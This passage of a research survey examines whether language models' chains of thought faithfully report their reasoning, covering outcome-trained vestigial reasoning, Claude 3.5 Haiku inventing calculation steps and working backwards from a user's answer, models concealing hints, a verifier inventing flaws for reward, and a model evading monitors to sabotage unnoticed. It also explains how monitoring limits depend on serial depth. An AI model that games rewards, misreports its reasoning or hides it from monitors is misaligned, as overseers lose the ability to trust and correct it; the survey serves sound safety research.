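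Newer methods therefore combine the two and give priority to the final answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses step scores only to rank wrong attempts, so that training does not systematically favour fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) base a method on the surprising 2022 result. Their model labels each step of a solution, then judges whether the outcome is right, and is rewarded only for that judgment. Accurate step labels help it judge the outcome, so its labelling improves even though nobody grades the labels. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to do this well from only 3,200 solutions.

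Proofs needed a different approach because they often have no final answer to check. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists its flaws and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0. At first they rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores, but it could get full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. So they added a second model that checks whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. By that model's ratings, the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores did not change and so had given no sign of how good the stated reasons were.

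Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and grades its own work, with about a quarter of the reward given for grading itself accurately. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest in which the best human score was 90. Grading whole derivations makes the written proof more likely to be correct, but a correct proof, like the windmill proof, can still leave out how its writer found it.

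### Writing a derivation to fit the answer

A model can also train on derivations that it wrote with the answer in view. Uesato and colleagues took their outcome-supervision cycle from *STaR* (2022), in which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues taught GPT-J to reason, starting from a handful of worked examples. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for each training question, and the researchers kept the rationales that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. The weakness of this cycle is that the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong.

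Their remedy was *rationalization*. When the model failed a question, they added the right answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for a rationale that led to it. Then they deleted the hint and trained the model on the question and the rationale, as if it had found the answer unaided. The rationale came from $p(r\mid x,y)$, where $x$ is the question, $r$ the rationale and $y$ the answer, but they trained on it as if it came from $p(r\mid x)$.

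Rationalization helped most clearly where the model had been weakest. After a single round with it, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR, and 72.5% with STaR and rationalization. On GSM8K, rationalization made little difference: accuracy was 10.7% with it and 10.1% without.

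Some rationales were empty, such as those that said only that the answer must have a certain property and that the right option has it. The filter keeps any text that precedes a correct answer, even a lucky guess, and a guess among five options is right one time in five. Crowdworkers still preferred STaR's rationales to human-written ones, but this preference measures plausibility, and Zelikman and colleagues attribute it mainly to the poor quality of the human rationales.

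A rationale of this kind is a post hoc explanation, but it enters the training data as a chain of thought. This alone doesn't make the model's later chains unfaithful, because at test time the model has no hint and writes its steps before its answer. However, the model has also practised writing steps toward an answer it already had, and the training cycle doesn't distinguish steps that help find the answer from steps that are merely consistent with it.

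### Teachers that hold the solution

A recent experiment suggests that text by a writer who already knows the solution also has a recognisable style. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used one model in two roles. The "student" saw only a problem and wrote an attempt. The "teacher", a fixed copy of the same model, also saw either a full solution or just an answer, and gave its own probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's attempt. The usual idea is to move the student's probabilities $p$ toward the teacher's $q$, so that the student learns the information only the teacher saw.

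With full solutions, this made the student worse. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 14.8% to about 9.4% on AIME 2024, a contest of 30 problems, and its responses shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500. He and colleagues then trained the student *away* from the teacher, toward a target proportional to

$$p\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{n},$$

which raises the probability of any token that the student favours more than the teacher does. The number $n$ sets how hard the training pushes. Accuracy rose to 39.6% with solution-holding teachers. With teachers that held only an answer, and one that matched the student's own, it rose to just 16.3%. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the 39.6% comes from a gentler push. At what appears to be the same strength, the solution-holding teacher gave about 34%, which is still far ahead.)

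The gap comes from how seeing a solution changes the teacher's style, not from anything the student learned about the problems. The student still reached 40.0% when the teacher was shown the solution to a different, randomly chosen problem. Seeing a solution cut the teacher's probability of "wait" to about a third of its normal value and also made "but" and "check" less likely. Moving the student away from the teacher brought back these words and the longer reasoning that follows them. A matching final answer lowered the probability of "wait" only to about seven tenths of normal, and mainly made the teacher more likely to stop.

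Even a much stronger teacher became less useful when it was given the solution. Its student averaged 51.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 53.6% when the teacher saw only the problem. This fits Xiang and colleagues' argument about textbooks, that someone who already knows the solution leaves out the hesitation and checking that a solver needs. The evidence comes from one family of fairly small models, and the comparison of solutions with answers is based on those 30 problems.

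### Why written steps can stop mattering

Reinforcement learning on checked answers avoids tidied examples, since the model learns from its own attempts. It might seem that this would keep the steps honest, because bad steps should lead to wrong answers and lose reward. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, worked out when this is so. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after a correct chain of thought, $\beta$ the chance after an incorrect one, and $p_c$ the share of attempts whose chain is correct. With many attempts per problem, the average advantage, which decides whether training makes an attempt more or less probable, tends to

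$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for correct chains and }\ \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for incorrect ones,}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half of the chains are correct, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.3. Then correct chains get an average advantage of about +0.61 and incorrect ones about −0.61, so training favours correct chains although it never looks at them.

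The advantages depend on the gap $\alpha-\beta$. Suppose that during training the network learns to reach the answer within a forward pass, and now gets it right nine times in ten whatever it has written first. Then $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.9 and both advantages are zero. Careful, careless and irrelevant steps all get the same reward, so training doesn't keep the text accurate. It doesn't remove the text either, unless it penalizes length. The steps may persist because they went along with reward earlier in training, so they are called *vestigial reasoning*, after organs that animals keep but no longer use. A reader who takes such text for the route to the answer will be wrong, even though the text isn't a hidden code or an attempt to mislead.

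In April 2026 Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut each chain of thought after every token $k$ of its $T$ tokens, forced an answer, and compared the probability $p_k$ of the model's final answer with its probability $p_T$ after the full chain:

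$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities agree. A "causal importance of reasoning" (CIR) near zero therefore means that the model's answer was already set before it wrote any reasoning. This score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. A second score, "sufficiency of reasoning", measures whether another model reaches the same answer from the chain alone as from the chain and the question together. It fell on 17 tasks. In puzzles about transforming a grid of numbers, for example, accuracy could rise while the written steps became vague plans.

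Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without a chain of thought. On the tasks where both scores had ended low, it did about as well, and on average five points better. This is strong evidence that the model no longer needed the steps on those tasks. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports an extreme case in a model that picks an answer after seeing several candidate solutions. During training, its reasoning shrank until it often just repeated the placeholder text from its instructions, and training it without any reasoning reduced accuracy only slightly.

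### Where the steps still earn their reward

One objection is that all this applies only to problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. When a problem is too long for one forward pass, bad steps lead to wrong answers and $\alpha$ stays well above $\beta$. Yu and colleagues found that on tasks that ended with a high score on either measure, models were about 18 points more accurate with reasoning than without it. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

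*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this reply for a small case. A model is given the links of two separate chains in jumbled order and a starting point, and must find where that point's chain ends. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no network of fixed depth can always answer in one step. A one-layer network can do it if it writes down the points as it goes, though it could also succeed by wandering back and forth until it happened on the end. Training that rewards only the final answer leads the network to follow the chain link by link. The network works out each step from the point it has just written, so the text is the computation. Training must include enough easy examples, which start near the end of a chain, or learning becomes infeasible as chains grow longer. The proof covers a very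 simplified network, but experiments with Qwen models on mathematics gave results consistent with it.

The evidence for larger models is less direct. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained on checked answers, and counted an attempt as a success only if a judge model found both its reasoning and its answer correct. The trained version did better however many attempts they allowed, up to 1,024. This shows that the written reasoning became more correct, but not that the model relies on it. If an early internal guess shapes both the steps and the answer, correct steps will accompany right answers even when the answer doesn't depend on them, and the formula would still reward those steps.

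The reply is also weaker outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that when the reward is a user's reported satisfaction, a bad process such as manipulating the user may raise the score, so rewarding the outcome no longer favours a good process.

Fairly light training can make a model's written steps matter more to its answer. Yu and colleagues worked on eight tasks where both of their scores had been near zero. They fine-tuned the model on 64 solutions that a stronger model had written as if for a student, then applied the usual reinforcement learning. Causal importance ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy also rose. Adding either score to the reward also worked, without example solutions or any loss of accuracy. A high score doesn't guarantee a complete account, because a chain can lead another model to the right answer while omitting steps that the original model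 needed.

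## Two views of explanations: reconstructions after the fact, or partial reports

Training can produce a model whose answer depends on its written steps, or one that could reach the same answer without them, so it is unclear what to expect of an explanation. Some researchers treat explanations as *reconstructions*, which need not depend on the computation they describe, and others treat them as *partial reports*, which do.

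### The case for reconstruction

When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how it added 36 and 59, it generates the explanation token by token, just as it generated the answer, 95. Herrewijnen and colleagues, following an argument by Sarkar, point out that this process has no extra information about how the model got 95, and conclude that such an explanation is unlikely to be real introspection.

That goes too far if it means the model has no access to its earlier computation. Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks whose attention steps can read activations from earlier tokens. Traces of the addition are therefore still available while Haiku writes its explanation, though it may not use them.

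Herrewijnen and colleagues give two more reasons to doubt models' explanations. Asking a model for an explanation can change its answer, so the explanation may not apply to the answer it would otherwise have given. Models also tend to agree with users and to make things up, so they can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In studies the paper cites, people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

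*CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) extends the doubt to chains of thought. About a quarter of the papers it surveys treat a chain of thought as a way of interpreting the model, and those in high-stakes fields rely on this heavily. Barez and colleagues would still use chains of thought to communicate, but would not accept one as an explanation without further checks, such as changing the model's activations and seeing whether the answer changes as the text implies.

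### Why grading explanations may not help

One remedy is to have people grade explanations and train the model on the grades, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem with this. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The people see nothing wrong, though the AI's activations may represent the theft. To find out what the activations represent, the people train a "reporter" to read them and answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?"

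Training might produce a reporter that translates what the activations represent, or one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. Both get full marks if the graders are right about every training example. But if the graders are wrong about 3 examples in 100, the translator scores 97% and the simulator of human beliefs scores 100%, so the grades favour the simulator. The two reporters give different answers in exactly the cases that people get wrong, such as the theft.

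Training could affect explanations of arithmetic in the same way. A grader who knows only the school method would probably accept "I carried the 1" and mark down an accurate account of Haiku's two paths. This thought experiment shows that good grades cannot rule out the simulator, but it doesn't establish that training will produce it. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of cleverer training methods and, for each one, described a situation in which it might still fail.

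### A square root, a cosine and a hint

Anthropic compared Haiku's chains of thought with the model's activations and found examples of both faithful and invented steps. In all of the problems, which Lindsey and colleagues describe in more detail, the last step is to multiply a number by 5 and round down.

When the number was the square root of 0.64, Haiku wrote out the steps, and its activations included features for the square root of 64. The written step therefore matched something the network had computed.

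When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't easily work out, Haiku claimed to have calculated it, but Anthropic found no evidence that it had. Anthropic compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which is giving an answer with no regard for whether it is true.

In a third version, the user asked about the same cosine and mentioned getting 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying it by 5 gives 4. The graph showed that Haiku had worked backwards to 0.8 from the user's 4, using the fact that the next step was to multiply by 5. The cosine is about 0.755 (in radians), so the right answer is 3.

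The evidence that the model worked backwards is stronger than the evidence that it skipped the calculation. Anthropic traced a path from the user's 4 to the 0.8, but for the skipped calculation it only failed to find any sign of one, using a method that captures a fraction of what the model computes. Both cases are also single short prompts. Tracing even a few dozen words took hours of human work, so nobody has checked a long chain of thought this way.

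Simpler methods cover more examples. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations just before the chain of thought begins, and found that instruction-tuned models have often settled on an answer by then. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used similar classifiers to detect, before a model had written anything, that it would slant its reasoning towards a planted hint. A classifier that predicts the answer doesn't prove that the later text has no effect, because the model may initially favour one answer and still change it while writing. But when the classifier is right nearly every time, the text probably has little effect on the answer.

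### Why long problems need text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives the best argument for partial reports, which is based on the structure of the transformer. During a forward pass, information moves only upwards, from one layer to the next. Attention can fetch activations from earlier tokens, but only from lower layers. A result in the top layer can therefore get back to the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again. So a calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow has to pass through the text.

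Suppose someone swaps five cups a thousand times and asks a model for their final order. The model could write down the order after each swap and work out the next order from the previous one. The text then serves as its working memory, so removing it would remove part of the calculation.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that the computational power a transformer gains from generating intermediate tokens depends on how the number of those tokens grows with the input length, $n$.

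| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within a small class called TC⁰, which probably excludes following the cups |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems that a computer with very little memory can solve, which probably excludes finding out whether a one-way route connects two points |
| About $n$ | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
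| A polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

("Probably" stands for standard conjectures in complexity theory.) The central result is that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)).$$

If a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can do a task in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can do it with $t(n)$ intermediate tokens. In the proof, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. To retrieve what the machine last stored in a given location, it uses attention to find the token that recorded it.

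These results concern what some transformer could do, using a slightly idealised form of attention. They do not show that training produces such a transformer, although Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that it does for one simple task. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't establish how many swaps a particular model can follow without writing anything down.

To get numbers for real models, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measured the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For a network that has $S$ parameters and computes a function $f$, they define depth as

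$$\text{Depth}(f)=\min_{\substack{\text{circuits } C \text{ for } f\\ \text{of size poly}(S)}}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C}\text{Length}(P).$$

A circuit here is a way of breaking $f$ into operations on one or two numbers, and the length of its longest path is the number of operations that have to happen one after another. Adding four numbers has depth 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums can be added. Taking the minimum over circuits means a clumsy implementation doesn't count as deeper reasoning. The size limit rules out a table of every possible input and its answer, which would be shallow but impossibly large.

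The depth is at most 4,490 operations for Google's smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest. With a chain of thought, the model can go through up to that many operations again for each new token, and the tokens it writes along the way are readable.

Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand what a model writes, because it learned to write from human text. They acknowledge that a model could in principle use words with private meanings, and that a chain of thought may show only the harmless part of the reasoning while the rest stays in the activations.

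### Why an explanation has to leave things out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, offer a second argument that explanations are partial reports. A transformer's computation is spread over many activations that work in parallel, while an explanation is a single sequence of words. Putting the computation into words means compressing it and choosing what to mention. Even attribution graphs must be pruned heavily before anyone can read them, and an explanation of a few sentences has to omit far more.

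If explanations are partial reports, a missing cause does not make an explanation false. A model may follow a planted hint, write reasoning that actually leads it to the answer, and never mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found that such a chain of thought can still carry some of the hint's influence on the answer. They suggest that an explanation has enough detail when an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction, though an explanation that meets this standard might still omit the hint. They also worry that developers who equate omission with unfaithfulness will train models to mention hints rather than to describe their reasoning accurately.

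Compression could explain why Haiku left out its estimate of the sum, but not why it invented steps, as when it said it had carried a 1 or calculated a cosine. Zaman and Srivastava accept this limit and do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful.

### Where the two views disagree

Distinguishing chains of thought from post hoc explanations resolves much of the disagreement. The argument from serial computation applies to a chain of thought, but not to a post hoc explanation such as Haiku's account of carrying the 1. The case for reconstruction is strongest for these post hoc explanations.

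The argument about graders assumes that the explanation itself is graded, so it applies less to text that isn't. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says that OpenAI has tried since its first reasoning model not to supervise the chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. This removes the direct pressure to write what people would believe, but some indirect pressure may remain because the same weights produce the chain of thought and the graded answer. An ungraded chain of thought can still have no effect on the answer, as Yu and colleagues found on many of their puzzles.

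The difficulty of the problem matters too. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between the *necessity* of thinking out loud, when a model can't do a task without it, and the *propensity* to do it even when it isn't needed. On an easy problem only propensity applies, and they don't consider it a robust basis for monitoring because a change in training may remove it. Nobody knows how much of the useful reasoning in today's chains of thought comes from each.

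The argument applies to long problems that a model gets right, because a model that guesses or copies the user's answer doesn't need working memory. The cosine problem was hard for Haiku, and Haiku still invented the written steps, but it didn't solve the problem, so this case isn't a counterexample. The argument is better evidence that the text contains some of the reasoning than that every line is true.

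The value of an incomplete explanation depends on its use. A student who wants to learn a method may lose nothing if the model omits a hint that it noticed. But an auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model penalised applicants for typing in capitals needs a detail that a true but incomplete explanation may omit. For safety, much depends on whether the most harmful actions require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for plans that involve avoiding detection, but they call the general question open.

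### What recurrent depth changes

The argument from serial computation assumes that a model can't compute for longer before its next token. In September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used *recurrent depth* in its new model, Astra. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that an ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once. A transformer with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends it through some of the layers several times, and each pass starts from the previous pass's activations. The model writes nothing between passes. Looping makes a model of a given size more capable, and studies have found that a looped transformer can match an ordinary one with 50% to 90% less computing power.

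The effect on the argument depends on the number of loops. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* estimates the depth of an ordinary transformer as roughly

$$\text{layers}\times\big(4\lceil\log_2(\text{width})\rceil+\lceil\log_2(\text{text length})\rceil+17\big),$$

where the width is the number of activations that pass between layers at each token. The depth of a looped transformer is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens. Each layer adds 86, so the depth is 5,160. Looping all the layers twice gives 10,320, the same as for an ordinary model with 120 layers. Looping them 32 times gives about 165,000, whereas no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. So with a few loops, long reasoning must still pass through text, though "long" means somewhat longer than before. With hundreds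 of loops, very little reasoning might need to.

Some designs have no fixed limit on hidden calculation, even with few loops. In Huginn, a research model with recurrent depth, an early loop at one token can read the output of a late loop at an earlier token. Information can then pass from later layers back to earlier ones without becoming text, so the hidden calculation can continue for as long as the model keeps writing, even if it writes filler. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI hasn't said enough about Astra to rule this out.

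### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI's documents do not confirm that any released model uses recurrent depth. Neither OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on the day of release, nor Pachocki's essay, published three days later, mentions it. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not describe the architecture.

Press accounts of OpenAI's position conflict. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's story. In the most specific public statement, a social media post quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Pachocki puts the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right,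 Astra still has to write down long reasoning, whether or not it loops.

OpenAI confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. It infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues would predict.

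It is unclear whether looping contributed to the decline in monitoring. Pachocki gives three other reasons for the decline: models now mix reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much more capable without writing any reasoning. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, also rejects looping as the explanation, in an article translated by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. He argues that better models make fewer mistakes and so need to write out less reasoning. Redwood Research considers the cause unknown, but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing a lot.

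The best available test asked models to follow long chains of small calculations and give only the final value. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports that Astra could handle chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as GPT-4. On revised problems that ruled out some statistical shortcuts, it still led every other OpenAI model by a factor of about three. The post treats this as surprising for a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4.

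This may be less surprising than it looks. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without written reasoning, where length is the time a task takes people. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. However, the estimate is uncertain, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

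That result also makes "a factor of two" less reassuring. Experts on circuits told Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, whom the same post quotes, that a limit on depth is of little use unless it is very low. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worries that OpenAI may be able to increase the number of loops later with little or no further training. Research so far gives little sign that this would improve large models. Huginn averaged 32 loops in training, but the largest looped model that researchers have described, which is several times bigger, uses two.

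If models need text less to reason, partial reports will depend more on models' propensity to write their reasoning down, which developers may be able to train. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a purpose-built training objective made chains of thought more useful for predicting what models would do, including in models whose chains had become less informative. It is still unknown whether the gain survives further training.

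## What hint tests measure, and why their numbers disagree

To find out whether a model writes down what influenced its answer, researchers need to know at least one of the influences. In a *hint test*, they plant one themselves.

### One question, asked twice

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use an example about an imaginary people, the Huhulians. 30% of them own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians own at least four? The options include 7.2%, which is right, and 24%. A hint test on this question would have four steps:

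1. The researchers ask the plain question. The model multiplies 0.3 by 0.24 and picks 7.2%.
2. They ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 24%.
3. If the model now picks 24%, they keep the case. If it picks anything else, they drop it, because nothing suggests that the hint worked.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it credits the hint.

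A chain of thought with the line "the professor is probably right, so 24%" passes, while one with the line "the question tells us that 24% own four or more" fails. Most papers use "faithfulness rate" for the share of kept cases that pass, but it only measures how often one known influence is disclosed.

Some answers would have changed even without a hint, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic corrected for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Let $p$ be the share of answers that move to the hinted option and $q$ the share that move to some other option. With $n$ options, $n-2$ are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If chance moves are spread evenly, the hinted option receives $q/(n-2)$ of them. The share of moves to the hinted option that the hint caused, $\alpha$, and the normalised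 score are then

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}, \qquad F_{\text{norm}}=\min\!\left(\frac{F_{\text{raw}}}{\alpha},\,1\right).$$

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, and none of its first answers is the hinted one. After the hint, 40 answers move to the hinted option and 12 move to the other two options. Chance then explains about 6 of the 40 moves, so $\alpha$ is 34/40, or 0.85. If the model credits the hint in 17 of those 40 cases, the raw score is 42.5% and the normalised score is 50%.

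### Editing the reasoning instead of the question

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing cues to prompts, for example by arranging the answers to worked examples in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The models followed these cues without mentioning them.

Lanham and colleagues edited the model's reasoning instead of the question. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter assistant, whose chains of thought averaged four sentences. In the truncation test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer each time. In the corruption test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. When the mistake changed 24% to 20% in the TV problem, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not among the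 options, and chose 4.67%.

The last two columns below show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where they cut or corrupted the text.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
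| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The assistant relied on its written reasoning most on hard questions, but greater reliance did not consistently bring a larger gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, the reasoning often decided the answer but raised accuracy by only one point. Larger models relied on their reasoning less on most of the tasks.

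Two further edits tested whether the text helps in some hidden way. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain in accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not help. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, so its exact wording probably did not carry hidden information. These results come from a 2023 model with short chains of thought and may not hold for newer models.

An editing test can show that an answer depends on the model's written reasoning, but it can't reveal an influence that the reasoning leaves out. A hint test can reveal that omission, but it can't show whether the rest of the reasoning affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues add that reasoning can affect the answer and still be inaccurate, and that reasoning written after the decision can still be accurate.

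### The figures of 25% and 39%

Early in 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reported that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. Chen and colleagues then found that even reasoning models usually don't mention the hints they use. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 six types of hint, including a professor's opinion and fake metadata containing the answer. According to Anthropic, Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For a group of more worrying hints, such as a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

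Chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that disclosed it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space. The models also tended to disclose hints less often on harder questions.

Chen and colleagues then trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the outcome. They hoped that a model that relied more on its chain of thought would disclose more in it. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects, and at 20% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often made up an argument for the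 wrong answer instead.

Anthropic acknowledges that these quizzes were artificial and that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought. The quizzes therefore test what Korbak and colleagues call the propensity to reason in text, and provide little evidence about problems that require written reasoning.

### Twelve open models

Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The five types of hint that added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models credited the hint in 69.7% of those cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest at 89.9%. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

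R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young gives several possible reasons. The new hints were more explicit, and one told the model to use the information. The company serving R1 may have updated it, and the two judges may have applied different standards.

Young also searched for words such as "professor" and "grader" in the thinking text and the final answer. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress mention of the hint in what they show users. That may be too strong, because a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning. It would be suppression only if final answers left out the hint more often than other reasoning steps. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

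### The same texts under three judges

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 texts in three ways. The first method searched for 38 word patterns. The second sent the texts that matched no pattern to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. In the third, the Sonnet judge decided whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

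| Hint | Word search | Word search and panel | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All hints | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

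(The published overall rate for the word search alone is lower than the rows suggest, which the paper does not explain.)

The judges disagreed most about the professor. The panel method and Sonnet gave the same verdict on 56.5% of those texts, which sounds like moderate agreement. But two judges who passed 97.3% and 53.9% of texts at random would agree 53.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

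$$\kappa=\frac{0.565-0.537}{1-0.537}\approx 0.06,$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. For hints about the grader it was 0.42.

The disagreement was also almost entirely one-sided. The panel method passed 883 texts about the professor that Sonnet failed, and Sonnet passed only two that the panel method failed. Young's typical example is a text that says the professor suggested B, then analyses chemical properties and says it "also" arrives at B. The word search counts this as disclosure because the text mentions the professor. Sonnet fails it because the text presents the analysis, not the professor, as the reason.

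Young considers both readings defensible, and they suit different purposes. This text is enough for a reader who wants to be warned that a hint was present, but it probably misleads one who wants to know why the model chose B, since the model chose a different answer without the professor's hint.

The choice of judge changes rankings as well as scores. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve models under the panel method, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two methods was only 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90, which contradicts the claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings are stable. Without human labels, Young could not determine which judge was more accurate.

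Instructions to a judge can also favour one verdict. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), the judge must answer "not verbalised" whenever it is uncertain. This is a reasonable way to avoid overstating disclosure, but it counts unclear writing as non-disclosure.

### Right hints and wrong hints

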